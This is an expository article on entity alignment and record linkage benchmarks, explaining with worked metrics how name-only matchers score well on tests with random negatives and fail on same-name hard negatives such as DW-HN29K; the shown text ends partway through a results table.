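# Name shortcuts in matching benchmarks: why name-based matchers score well on standard tests and fail against same-name negatives

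## Matching tasks, names and the scores used to judge them

*Romeo and Juliet* is the name of both a tragedy that William Shakespeare wrote before 1597 and a film that Franco Zeffirelli directed in 1968. The play and the film are different entities. An entity is a particular real-world thing, such as a person, a place, a company or a film. Anyone who combines two arts databases has to match the play's record in one to its record in the other, and keep both separate from the film's records.

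A matcher is a system that takes two items and judges whether they refer to the same entity. The items may be database records, mentions in a text, or nodes of a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object). Statisticians who join files about people call this task record linkage. Finding which nodes of two knowledge graphs stand for the same entity is called entity alignment. In both tasks, names are the easiest thing to compare, and a system that compares only names is a name matcher. It may check whether two names are identical, measure how similar they are as strings, or turn each name into a vector with a neural network and compare the vectors.

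A matcher can err by missing a match, which leaves a duplicate, or by merging two distinct things. *HELEA* (Jang, Kim and Ko, 2026), a paper on entity alignment, names false merges as a main ethical risk of the task. If a matcher merges two people named Jim Jones into one node, the error spreads to anything built on the merged graph.

### Two forms of test

In a ranking test, the evaluator gives the matcher a query and a candidate pool, the set of items in which it must find the query's match. The matcher scores every candidate and sorts the pool by score. Entity alignment papers mostly test this way. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, uses the same kind of test for record linkage, with a program that narrows a file to a short list for each query and then ranks the list.

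The other form is a yes/no test on given pairs. A pair is positive if its two items refer to the same entity and negative otherwise. The matcher scores each pair and labels it a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

*On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues, 2020) points out that a ranking depends only on the order of scores within one query's pool, whereas an automatic yes/no decision needs one threshold for all pairs. Ranking tests also usually use pools that contain a match, so they have no penalty for linking a query that has none. In one test on North Carolina voter files, Dasanaike removed the true match for every fifth query and counted any link for those queries as an error.

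Test results depend heavily on where the negatives come from. Random negatives are pairs that the test's builders draw without regard to similarity. Their names almost never match, since most things have different names. A same-name hard negative is a negative pair whose items share a name, like the play and the film. The name overlap rate measures this difference as the share of pairs with identical names, counted separately for positives and negatives.

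### Six scored pairs

The table below has three queries, each with a pool of two candidates. The scores are made up. The words after each comma identify the entity for the reader and are not part of its name.

| Query | Candidate | Pair | Names identical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo and Juliet, the play | Romeo and Juliet, the play | positive | yes | 0.95 |
| Romeo and Juliet, the play | Romeo and Juliet, the 1968 film | negative | yes | 0.90 |
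| Romeo and Juliet, the 1968 film | Romeo e Giulietta, the 1968 film | positive | no | 0.60 |
| Romeo and Juliet, the 1968 film | Romeo and Juliet, the 1936 film | negative | yes | 0.85 |
| Romeo and Juliet, Prokofiev's ballet | Romeo and Juliet, Prokofiev's ballet | positive | yes | 0.92 |
| Romeo and Juliet, Prokofiev's ballet | Hamlet, the play | negative | no | 0.10 |

Two of the three positives and two of the three negatives have identical names, so the name overlap rate is 2/3 for both groups. *Hamlet* is the kind of negative a random draw produces; the other two are same-name hard negatives.

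### Scores for rankings

Let N be the number of queries and rᵢ the rank of the true match for query i. Hit@1 is the share of queries for which the true match comes first, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank:

Hit@1 = (number of queries with rᵢ = 1) / N

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

In the table, the true match ranks first for the play and the ballet. It ranks second for the 1968 film, because the 1936 film scores higher than the Italian title. Hit@1 is therefore 2/3, or 0.67, and MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 0.83. MRR gives partial credit for a near miss, which is why Berrendorf and colleagues describe it as a soft version of the hit score. Both measures are still standard in the field, according to *Debate to Align* (2026), a paper that has several language model agents debate alignments.

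Ties complicate both measures. A matcher that only checks whether names are identical gives the play and the 1968 film the same score for the query about the play, so its result depends on how the evaluation ranks tied candidates. Berrendorf and colleagues examined published code and found several rules in use. The optimistic rank places the true match ahead of everything it ties with, the pessimistic rank places it behind, and the realistic rank, which they recommend, is the mean of the two. Some programs leave the order of ties to their sorting routine. For exact name comparison on the table above, the optimistic rule gives a Hit@1 of 2/3 and the pessimistic rule 1/3.

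The size of the pool also affects the score. In the common protocol for entity alignment, the pool contains only entities that occur in some test pair, so a smaller test set means fewer wrong candidates. Berrendorf and colleagues evaluated the same trained model on test sets of different sizes and saw Hit@1 rise as the sets shrank. A Hit@1 of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else was in the pool, especially how many of the wrong candidates had the right name.

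### Scores for yes/no decisions

Yes/no scores start from counts. True positives (TP) are positive pairs that the matcher accepts, false positives (FP) are negative pairs that it accepts, and false negatives (FN) are positive pairs that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are real matches, recall is the share of real matches that the matcher accepts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

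precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

With a threshold of 0.8, the matcher in the table accepts four pairs, of which two are real matches (the play and the ballet) and two are namesakes. It rejects a third real match, the film under its Italian title. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and F1 is 4/(4 + 2 + 1), or 0.57. The four accepted pairs are the only ones with identical names, so plain name comparison would get the same F1. With a threshold of 0.5, the same matcher scores give an F1 of 0.75, because the film is now accepted and no more negatives are.

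AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this dependence on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Ties count as one half, as in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019):

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

Here a "win" is a combination of one positive and one negative in which the positive scores higher. Three positives and three negatives make nine combinations. The positives at 0.95 and 0.92 each beat all three negatives, and the one at 0.60 beats only *Hamlet*. That makes seven wins and no ties, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

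### What a constant yes earns

An F1 of 0.57 may look like a modest success. It is less than a matcher would get by accepting every pair unread. Suppose a test has n pairs, of which a share p is positive. The always-yes baseline, a classifier that calls every pair a match, has TP = pn, FP = (1 − p)n and FN = 0, and so

F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p)

When half the pairs are positive, this is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. When one pair in ten is positive, it is 0.18, and when nine in ten are, it is 0.95. An F1 value therefore means little unless the reader knows p.

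The floor is a constant answer rather than a coin toss because random guessing achieves its highest F1 when it always accepts. Flach and Kull show in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that a classifier that accepts pairs at random with probability q has precision p and recall q, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which increases with q until q reaches 1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove the related result that if a classifier gives every example the same score, accepting every example maximises expected F1.

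Researchers commonly choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on a validation set. If the scores do not separate positives from negatives, this threshold will be so low that the matcher accepts nearly every pair, and the published F1 on a balanced test will be near 0.67, with recall near 1. AUROC is harder to inflate in this way, because uninformative scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the value of p.

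### When names are enough to pass

The same arithmetic shows when a name matcher will look strong. Take the simplest one, which accepts a pair if and only if the names are identical, and write a for the name overlap rate among positives and b for the rate among negatives. Then TP = apn, FP = b(1 − p)n and FN = (1 − a)pn. Putting these into the formulas gives

F1 = 2ap / (p + ap + b(1 − p))

AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

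Suppose half the pairs are positive and names agree in 80% of positives. If names agree in no negatives, the name matcher has an F1 of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.90. If they agree in all negatives, F1 falls to 0.57 and AUROC to 0.40, which is worse than chance. Similarly, in ranking, Hit@1 is at least a when no wrong candidate has the query's name.

Only a, b and p appear in these formulas, so a name matcher's result would be the same whether the records also contained dates, coordinates, cast lists and relations to other entities or contained only names. A name matcher therefore looks strong whenever names agree in most positives and few negatives. This condition is plausible, since Jang and colleagues found identical names in more than four fifths of the positives in one standard alignment test.

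### Shortcuts, and why names are an awkward case

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of real use. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement but falls to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned location rather than shape. At least three rules solve the original images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on more images of the same kind therefore can't show which rule a network uses.

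When defined as a cue instead of a rule, a shortcut predicts the right answer in a test but not in the conditions the test is meant to represent. There is no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three complementary views, which identify shortcuts by their failure on shifted data, by a non-causal link between cue and label, or by fragility under small adversarial changes. They observe that on all three views, a shortcut is easy to learn but does not solve the underlying task. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a precise variant of the first view. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and the spurious part adds information about the answer during training but not in deployment.

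Names do not fit that last definition well, because a film's name does a good deal to identify it, whereas the corner in which a star appears is irrelevant to whether it is a star. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish two kinds of suspect cue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Some, like punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and a good model should ignore them. Others, like negation words, have an effect that depends on context, so even an ideal model must use them, though they are never enough on their own. Names are much closer to the second kind.

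Record linkage has treated names as evidence for more than half a century. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter showed that the optimal linkage rule, the one that leaves the fewest pairs undecided at given error rates, is a likelihood ratio test, as *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recounts. The ratio is the probability of a pattern of agreement between two records of the same entity, divided by its probability between records of different entities. For exact agreement on the name alone, the ratio is a/b. Winkler notes in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* (2000) that agreement on a rare surname distinguishes people better than agreement on a common one. String similarity is a cruder guide. In Dasanaike's example, "Robert" and "Roberta" are in all likelihood two people, yet their names have a similarity of 0.97, while "Robert" and its nickname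 "Bob" have a similarity of 0.50.

The likelihood ratio also shows why a name can be enough to identify a match in a test but not in a large file. Suppose names agree in 80% of true matches and in one of every 100,000 non-matches, a ratio of 80,000. In a test with equal numbers of positives and random negatives, the odds that a pair with identical names is a match are 80,000 to 1, so nothing else needs checking. In a search for one person in a file of a million records, about ten strangers will have the same name, against an expected 0.8 true matches, so the odds that a given namesake is the right person are roughly 1 to 12. The name is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the search has far more non-matches for each true match.

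Names are good evidence, and a matcher is right to use them. The test is at fault if its results are the same whether or not the matcher uses anything else. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a simple check, which is to run a baseline that lacks the intended features and see whether it does surprisingly well. In matching, that baseline is a matcher that uses only names.

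## Entity alignment tests that a name lookup can pass

In 2026, Jang and colleagues ran exact name comparison on two standard tests of entity alignment. It ranked the right match first for 82.5% of queries when the graphs were DBpedia and Wikidata, and for 99.9% with DBpedia and YAGO. Other researchers had been warning about names in these tests since 2019 and had tried several fixes.

### Where the test pairs come from

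Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Toward Practical Entity Alignment Method Design* that more than 90% of entity alignment studies evaluate on a small group of established data sets, most of them samples from DBpedia, YAGO and Wikidata. DBpedia and YAGO are knowledge graphs derived from Wikipedia, and Wikidata is a separate database with close ties to it.

DBP15K, from 2017, consists of three tests that pair the English DBpedia with its Chinese, Japanese and French counterparts. Each test has 15,000 positive pairs, taken from the interlanguage links between Wikipedia articles on the same subject. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring and Evaluating Attributes, Values, and Structures for Entity Alignment* that the labelling of these links relies heavily on translating names, so the benchmark contains many pairs whose names translate into each other. They say name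 matching can align 60% to 80% of the pairs.

DWY100K followed in 2018. It pairs DBpedia with Wikidata and DBpedia with YAGO, has 100,000 matched pairs for each combination, and is entirely in English. The OpenEA sets of 2020, which include DW-15K and DY-15K, cover the same combinations with a better sampling method. The sampler first discards every entity that has no counterpart in the other graph. It then removes matched pairs, round by round, until the number of links per entity is distributed roughly as in the full graph. This makes the samples more realistic in structure, but the procedure does not use names.

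YAGO takes all its labels from Wikipedia titles, and DBpedia uses the same titles, so the two names in a DBpedia–YAGO pair are usually copies of one string. No two articles in one Wikipedia can have the same title, so the copied title works much like a shared ID number. Wikipedia's editors keep titles distinct by adding qualifiers where needed. For example, the play is "Romeo and Juliet", and Zeffirelli's film is "Romeo and Juliet (1968 film)".

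None of this mattered much at first, because the early neural matchers used only the links between entities, not their names. Jang and colleagues accept that random negatives were good enough for testing those matchers. This became a problem when matchers started using text.

### What names alone score

Jang and colleagues found identical names in 12,257 of the 15,000 positive pairs in DW-15K (81.71%) and 14,988 of the 15,000 in DY-15K (99.92%). Liu and colleagues had found a lower figure, 77.60%, for the DBpedia–YAGO half of DWY100K, but the remaining names differed only slightly, as in "George B. Rodney" and "George B Rodney". Part of the gap may come from cleaning, since Jang and colleagues' pipeline strips bracketed suffixes and normalises characters before comparing names.

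The table gives Hit@1 on the 10,500 test pairs of each set, with all systems run by Jang and colleagues.

| Matcher | Uses more than names | DW-15K | DY-15K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names | no | 0.825 | 0.999 |
| Identical names, then substrings | no | 0.844 | 1.000 |
| Name-only encoder | no | 0.899 | 0.993 |
| HLMEA (2025) | yes | 0.842 | 0.989 |
| UniEA (2025) | yes | 0.901 | 0.760 |
| SelfKG (2022) | yes | 0.920 | 0.998 |
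| ChatEA (2024) | yes | 0.955 | 0.980 |
| HELEA (2026) | yes | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| BERT-INT (2020) | yes | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The name-only encoder is a small off-the-shelf neural network. Exact name comparison scores almost the same as the name overlap rate on both sets, as expected if hardly any wrong candidate shares a name with the query.

On DY-15K, no system that reads more than names does better than exact name comparison, which supports Jang and colleagues' description of it as "effectively a name-matching test". Names alone leave some room for improvement on DW-15K. BERT-INT and HELEA find most of the matches that the encoder misses, so they must be using descriptions or the graph. But UniEA, a graph-based method published in 2025, scores only 0.002 higher than the encoder, and HLMEA, which uses language models to filter and select candidates, scores lower. Without the first three rows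 of the table, a reader would probably take 0.90 on DW-15K as evidence that a system understands how entities are related.

### The warnings

An early warning about these tests came from a matcher's near-perfect scores. *Collective Entity Alignment via Adaptive Features* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes the matcher, which adds up three similarities for each pair, based on the links in the graph, the meanings of the words in the names, and the spelling of the names. Spelling similarity is measured by the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other. The matcher then assigns partners across the whole test at once, so that no two queries get the same candidate. On resampled versions of the DBpedia–Wikidata and DBpedia–YAGO tests, its accuracy was 0.998 and 0.999, compared with 0.388 and 0.400 for the best matcher that used only links.

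Zeng and colleagues then removed one similarity at a time. Accuracy was 0.998 on both tests without the links, but fell to 0.915 and 0.937 without spelling. The graph structure, which these tests are meant to exercise, therefore contributed almost nothing. It contributed more on the Chinese–English part of DBP15K, where removing it lowered accuracy from 0.787 to 0.622. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the field needed harder single-language tests and left building them to future work.

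A year later, Liu and colleagues added a proper names-only baseline. NameBERT compares two entities by the vectors that BERT, a 2018 language model, produces for their names, which are machine-translated where necessary. On the Japanese and French parts of DBP15K, it beat all six of the compared matchers that ignored names. On the Chinese part it lost only to BootEA, by 0.604 to 0.629. On DBpedia–YAGO its Hit@1 was 0.9985, compared with 0.880 for MultiKE, which uses attributes and links as well as names. The extra information apparently made MultiKE worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the way it combines its sources.

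Berrendorf, Wacker and Faerman (2020), in *A Critical Assessment of State-of-the-Art in Entity Alignment*, got similar results with untrained name vectors. Names alone gave a Hit@1 between 0.56 and 0.84 on DBP15K, depending on the language and the type of vector. On an English–German test from another collection they gave 0.86, slightly above the trained score of one of the two leading graph networks. The researchers concluded that it is unfair to compare methods that use names with methods that do not.

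Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *An Industry Evaluation of Embedding-based Entity Alignment*, grouped the test pairs in a DBpedia–Wikidata dataset by how closely their names matched. RDGCN, a graph network that starts from name vectors, had a Hit@1 of 0.942 on pairs with the same name and 0.934 on pairs with close names, but only 0.305 on pairs where at least one side had no usable name. BootEA, which uses only links, scored 0.868 on same-name pairs and 0.753 on pairs missing a usable name. RDGCN's overall score of 0.629 therefore averaged very different results for pairs with and without usable names.

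Zhang and colleagues also built a test from two medical graphs in use at the Chinese technology company Tencent, only one of which came from an encyclopedia. RDGCN's Hit@1 fell to 0.306 on this test. Names are evidently not the only difficulty, because BootEA, which does not use names, fell even further, from 0.818 to 0.307, and RDGCN scored only 0.550 on the medical pairs with identical names.

In *A Critical Re-evaluation of Neural Methods for Entity Alignment* (2022), Leone, Huber and colleagues asked why PARIS, a non-neural system from 2011, kept beating neural ones. In one of their DBpedia–Wikidata tests, 9,978 of about 12,000 matchable test entities had some attribute, not necessarily the name, whose value was the same string in both graphs. Their version of PARIS, which compares values exactly, aligned 9,898 of these, while the neural system RDGCN aligned 7,884. These entities accounted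 for about 80% of the difference between the two systems, so PARIS's advantage came mostly from the reliability of plain string comparison.

### Deleting the names

To prevent matching by name, the OpenEA datasets leave out entity labels, but this only partly worked. RDGCN needs names to start from, so the OpenEA code looked for them in other attributes, such as a person's birth name. When it found none, it used the last part of the entity's web identifier, which for Barack Obama in DBpedia is "Barack_Obama".

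Berrendorf and colleagues measured the effect of this fallback in the denser versions of the two sets. In the DBpedia–YAGO test, the identifier restored the deleted name for about 81% of DBpedia entities. In the DBpedia–Wikidata test, it did so for all DBpedia entities, but 49% of Wikidata entities got a meaningless code such as Q3391163. The fallback therefore revealed answers in the first test but added noise to the second. Leone and colleagues prevented the name leak by replacing all identifiers with meaningless ones.

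They also measured how much the choice of attributes matters. With OpenEA's selection, RDGCN had an F1 of 0.342 on their DBpedia–Wikidata test and BERT-INT had 0.134. With all attributes of the original graphs restored, presumably including names, RDGCN had 0.810 and BERT-INT had 0.837. With no attributes, both had zero. BootEA, which ignores attributes, stayed between 0.37 and 0.39 throughout.

Deleting names has a more basic problem, which Zhang, Trisedya and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark and Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Graph Entity Alignment*, call "overkill". Real graphs have names, and testing a matcher on data without them gives a user little evidence of how it will handle them. Later work has put the names back, as the name-only scores on DW-15K and DY-15K show. A result on "DW-15K" can now come from either of two very different tests, one with names and one without.

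### Keeping the positives with dissimilar names

Liu and colleagues kept the names and changed the test pairs. They argued that in practice the easy pairs are often already aligned, which leaves the harder ones to match. Their hard setting for DBP15K uses NameBERT to score the name similarity of every known positive pair and puts the 60% with the least similar names in the test set. The remaining pairs are split at random into training (30% of the total) and validation (10%). A matcher is therefore tested on pairs whose names are less similar than those it learned from.

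The table shows Hit@1 in the regular setting and then in the hard one.

| Matcher | Reads names | Chinese–English | Japanese–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NameBERT | yes, only names | 0.60 → 0.38 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.79 |
| RDGCN | yes | 0.71 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.83 |
| AttrGNN (averaging version) | yes | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| MuGNN | no | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.41 |
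| BootEA | no | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.51 |

Liu and colleagues' own system, AttrGNN, handles names, other attributes and links separately before combining them. It still scores highest, which they take as evidence that attributes matter more when names are less helpful.

A names-only score of 0.79 is odd for a test meant to defeat names. The reason is arithmetic. Let h be NameBERT's Hit@1 in the regular setting. A share 1 − h of pairs defeats it, and even if every one of those pairs lands in the hard test, they can fill only (1 − h)/0.6 of it. The hard score should then be about

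1 − (1 − h)/0.6

This gives 0.34 for Chinese, 0.58 for Japanese and 0.79 for French, close to the actual 0.38, 0.60 and 0.79. French had too few pairs with dissimilar names to fill 60% of the data. The English-only sets, which have the worst name problem, had so few such pairs that Liu and colleagues built no hard version of them.

The drops are also a poor measure of how much a matcher depends on names. MuGNN, which does not use names, lost 0.09 on average over the three languages, while RDGCN lost 0.08. BootEA lost 0.13. Liu and colleagues explain BootEA's loss by the fact that it adds its own predictions to its training data, which works less well when the data are harder. That would not explain MuGNN's loss. Pairs with dissimilar names may also have less similar neighbourhoods, or training only on the easy pairs may lower every matcher's score.

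Chaurasiya, Surisetty and colleagues (2022), in *Entity Alignment For Knowledge Graphs*, made a milder version for English and French. They grouped entities by number of links and sampled from each group in proportion to its size, but were more likely to drop an entity the more similar its two names were. This reduces the number of easy pairs while preserving the graph's structure. Matching by name alone scored a Hit@1 of 0.69 on the ordinary set and still scored 0.57 on the new one.

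On this set, which has less name bias, RDGCN fell from 0.752 to 0.611; HGCN, a related graph network, fell from 0.779 to 0.656; and AttrE, which relies on many attributes, fell from 0.453 to 0.388. Chaurasiya and colleagues recommend methods like AttrE for data where names are unreliable, but their results support this only weakly. AttrE lost 14% of its starting score, compared with 19% for RDGCN and 16% for HGCN, and HGCN still scored far higher than AttrE. They report no result on this set for a matcher that ignores names, so their results don't show how much harder the set is in general.

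### Pairing graphs that name things differently

A third repair is to pair graphs that did not take their names from the same source. DBP-FB, from 2020, pairs DBpedia with Freebase, which draws on other sources, and 42% of its matched entities have different names. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, its drawback is that it has no attributes apart from names, so a matcher cannot compare birth dates, for example.

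DWY-NB takes its name variation from the usual graphs. An entity often has several name attributes filled in by different people, and where possible its builders picked one that differed from the name in the other graph. As a result, the names differ in 36% of the matched pairs. The builders also deleted a different quarter of the entities from each graph, so many of the remaining entities have no match. When they withheld attributes, including names, the scores of graph networks such as RDGCN and HGCN fell sharply, most by about half.

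Jiang and colleagues built ICEWS-WIKI by pairing Wikidata with a database of political events. It has 5,058 matched pairs, and fewer than half the entities on either side have a match. One graph has about 319 facts per entity and the other has 12. On their measure of how far matched entities have matching neighbours, the set scores 15.4%, compared with 63.4% for an English–French DBpedia set. They justify the benchmark mainly by these differences in scale and structure, and naming plays little part in their argument. They found that graph networks did badly, partly because noise from dissimilar neighbours drowned out the names. Making the links harder to use does not by itself lower a name lookup's score, and it may improve the lookup's ranking against other methods.

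### No namesakes to reject

All these repairs reduce a, the name overlap rate among positives, but leave b, the rate among negatives, close to zero. Exact name comparison then misses more matches but still makes almost no false ones. If b is zero, its precision is 1, and its F1 on a balanced yes/no test is 0.90 at the overlap rate of DW-15K and 0.73 at the 58% rate of DBP-FB.

A matcher could accept every pair with identical names and look at dates, places and relations only when the names differ. If it handled the pairs with different names well, it could get a near-perfect score on the hard setting, the low-bias French set and DBP-FB. It would also merge every Jim Jones in one graph with every Jim Jones in the other. These tests would not reveal that error, because hardly any query has a wrong candidate whose name matches the query's.

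DWY-NB, ICEWS-WIKI and the datasets of Leone and colleagues come closer to testing for the name shortcut because they include entities without a match, so a system that finds a partner for everything loses points. But a name matcher gets an unmatched entity wrong only if the other graph contains a different entity with the same name, and deleting entities at random seldom leaves one.

A system may handle one kind of difficulty well and the other very badly, because they require different abilities. To match *Romeo and Juliet* to *Romeo e Giulietta*, it has to find enough agreement elsewhere to outweigh a difference in names, while keeping the play apart from the film requires finding a disagreement that outweighs an identical name. Jang and colleagues reviewed the existing alignment benchmarks in 2026 and found none that used same-name entities as negatives, so they built DW-HN29K and DY-HN27K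 to supply them.

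## The same alignment tests with same-name negatives added

DW-HN29K pairs DBpedia with Wikidata, and DY-HN27K pairs DBpedia with YAGO. They keep most of the positive pairs from the older sets, DW-15K and DY-15K, and each adds 15,000 negative pairs, nearly all of them same-name hard negatives. A matcher must classify every pair as a match or a non-match.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) reports one such negative from the DBpedia–Wikidata data, *The Fast and the Furious*. DBpedia's node stands for the 2001 film, and Wikidata's stands for the whole film series. The two share a name and a director, so a matcher has to find a disagreement in their other facts. A language model labeled the pair a match, with a confidence of 8 out of 10.

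### How the builders found the negatives

Jang and colleagues start from full dumps of the graphs. For each entity, they collect the one-hop triples, the facts that link it directly to a value or to another entity, such as a film's director. They clean and filter these records and strip any suffix in parentheses from the names, so "Romeo and Juliet (1968 film)" becomes "Romeo and Juliet". Then they group the nodes whose cleaned names are identical. If two nodes in a group stand for different entities, the pair is a same-name hard negative. Finally, they add 15,000 of these negatives to the positives from the old test.

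This procedure needs no annotators because two nodes of one graph normally stand for two entities, so a node whose counterpart in the other graph is known should not match anything else there. But *SelfKG* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2022) notes that noisy real-world graphs often contain several copies of an entity. Two copies with the same name would be wrongly labeled as a hard negative.

| | DW-HN29K | DY-HN27K |
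|---|---|---|
| Positive pairs | 14,718 | 12,635 |
| Positives with identical names | 12,065 (82.0%) | 12,635 (100%) |
| Negative pairs | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Negatives with identical names | 14,861 (99.1%) | 15,000 (100%) |

DW-HN29K has 282 fewer positives than DW-15K. DY-HN27K lacks 2,365 of DY-15K's positives, about one in six, including the dozen pairs whose names differed.

The namesakes in DY-HN27K, the DBpedia–YAGO test, exist mostly because the cleaning removed the parenthetical qualifiers that had kept the two graphs' shared Wikipedia titles distinct. Anyone merging DBpedia with YAGO in practice could keep the qualifiers and match by title, so DY-HN27K is more useful as a model of two graphs with no common source of unique names. Wikidata allows many items to have the same label, so the negatives in DW-HN29K are closer to what a user of its graphs would encounter.

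### Exact name comparison, from the counts

The counts in the table above imply that exact name comparison accepts 12,065 positives and 14,861 negatives on DW-HN29K. It rejects the remaining 2,653 positives and 139 negatives.

precision = 12,065 / (12,065 + 14,861) = 0.448

recall = 12,065 / 14,718 = 0.820

F1 = 2 × 12,065 / (2 × 12,065 + 14,861 + 2,653) = 0.579

accuracy = (12,065 + 139) / 29,718 = 0.411

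With random negatives, its F1 would be about 0.90.

Jang and colleagues describe the result as barely above chance, which is true only if chance means a fair coin, which would get an F1 of about 0.50 here. The always-yes baseline gets an F1 of 2 × 14,718 / (2 × 14,718 + 15,000), or 0.662. Name comparison scores well below that baseline, and its accuracy is lower than the coin's.

Name comparison does worse than a constant answer because names now agree more often in negatives than in positives. The likelihood ratio for an identical name, which was very large with random negatives, is 0.820/0.991, or 0.83. An identical name is now weak evidence against a match, and a matcher could exploit that too. The AUROC of name comparison is 0.41.

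DY-HN27K has no such imbalance. All 27,635 pairs have identical names, so name comparison accepts every pair. It has a precision of 0.457, a recall of 1, an AUROC of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.628, the same F1 as always answering yes.

Random negatives remain in use on these graphs. In October 2026, some months after the new tests appeared, Ravideshik and Kejriwal compared 250 pairs that an alignment system had declared matches with 250 random pairs. For NeuSymEA, a system that combines neural and symbolic methods, language models predicted the matches without seeing the system's decision and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.981 to 1.000. At the name overlap rates of the old tests, exact name comparison would score an AUROC of about 0.91 on DBpedia–Wikidata and 1.00 on DBpedia–YAGO, so the DBpedia–YAGO result does not show that the language models used anything other than names.

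The same language models did badly on DBpedia–YAGO for another system, EasyEA. Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute this to the near-identical names in that data. This explanation is hard to accept, because true matches with near-identical names are easier to tell from random pairs, and the models did not do badly on the NeuSymEA pairs from the same two graphs.

### How HELEA scores a pair

Jang and colleagues built a matcher, HELEA, alongside the tests. It combines an encoder and a language model, using a weighted average of their scores to decide the result.

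The encoder is a small pretrained network that turns text into a vector. Its input for each entity is the entity's name followed by its one-hop triples, cut off at 256 tokens. Jang and colleagues train the encoder to give matching entities similar vectors and other entities dissimilar ones, and it scores a pair by the similarity of their vectors. "Structure" in this system therefore means the text of an entity's immediate facts, including its neighbours' names, without information from further out in the graph.

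For each query, the ten candidates with the highest encoder scores go to the language model, Gemma 4 31B, which gets no extra training. Ten is enough for DW-15K, where the true match is among the first ten for 99.5% of queries. The prompt lists the facts about the query and about each candidate, along with the encoder's ranks and scores. It also warns that entities with identical names can be completely different. The model returns a ranking with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The final score is

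score = α × (encoder score) + (1 − α) × (language model's confidence)

Suppose the encoder gives the play and the 1968 film a score of 0.90 because their names and many of their facts agree, but the language model gives them 0.10 because only one has a director and a running time. With α at 0.75, the final score is 0.70. Lowering α to 0.25 reduces it to 0.30, because a lower α gives more weight to the language model's score.

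The yes/no tests use the same list of ten, and the program reads off the confidence for the pair in question. HELEA's language model can therefore compare a candidate with the others on the list before it assigns a confidence, which a matcher that scores one pair at a time can't do.

Jang and colleagues chose α and the threshold on data held out from training. The Hit@1 column below comes from a validation split of DW-15K, and the F1 columns come from 10,000 held-out pairs for each graph combination.

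| α | Hit@1, DW-15K | F1, DBpedia–Wikidata | F1, DBpedia–YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (encoder only) | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.902 |
| 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.932 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.836 | 0.948 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.949 |
| 0.00 (language model only) | 0.999 | 0.867 | 0.947 |

HELEA uses an α of 0.75 for ranking tests and 0.25 for the same-name tests. Its two headline results, a Hit@1 of 0.993 on DW-15K and an F1 of 0.967 on DW-HN29K, therefore come from different settings. This probably matters little, since Hit@1 in the table hardly changes with α.

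The F1 columns need a separate baseline, the score from accepting every pair. About 73% of the held-out DBpedia–YAGO pairs are positive, so the baseline there is 0.84, compared with about 0.62 for DBpedia–Wikidata. The encoder's 0.902 on DBpedia–YAGO is therefore less impressive than it looks. Jang and colleagues warn that a threshold tuned on so many positives may accept too many pairs in DY-HN27K, where only 46% are positive.

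HELEA also scores much higher on DW-HN29K (0.967) than on the held-out pairs (0.881). The held-out pairs are a random sample of millions of pairs from the full graphs, while the positives of DW-HN29K come from a selected sample of well-connected entities. HELEA can evidently make many more mistakes on other data with the same kind of negatives, so 0.967 is a poor estimate of how it would handle namesakes in general.

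### How the other matchers did

The table gives F1 on DW-HN29K, lowest first.

| Matcher | Uses a large language model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical names | no | 0.579 |
| Accept every pair | no | 0.662 |
| Name-only encoder | no | about 0.66 |
| BERT-INT | no | about 0.66 |
| BERT-INT, trained further on same-name negatives | no | under 0.69 |
| HLMEA | yes | 0.85 |
| HELEA's encoder alone | no | 0.853 |
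| ChatEA | yes | 0.915 |
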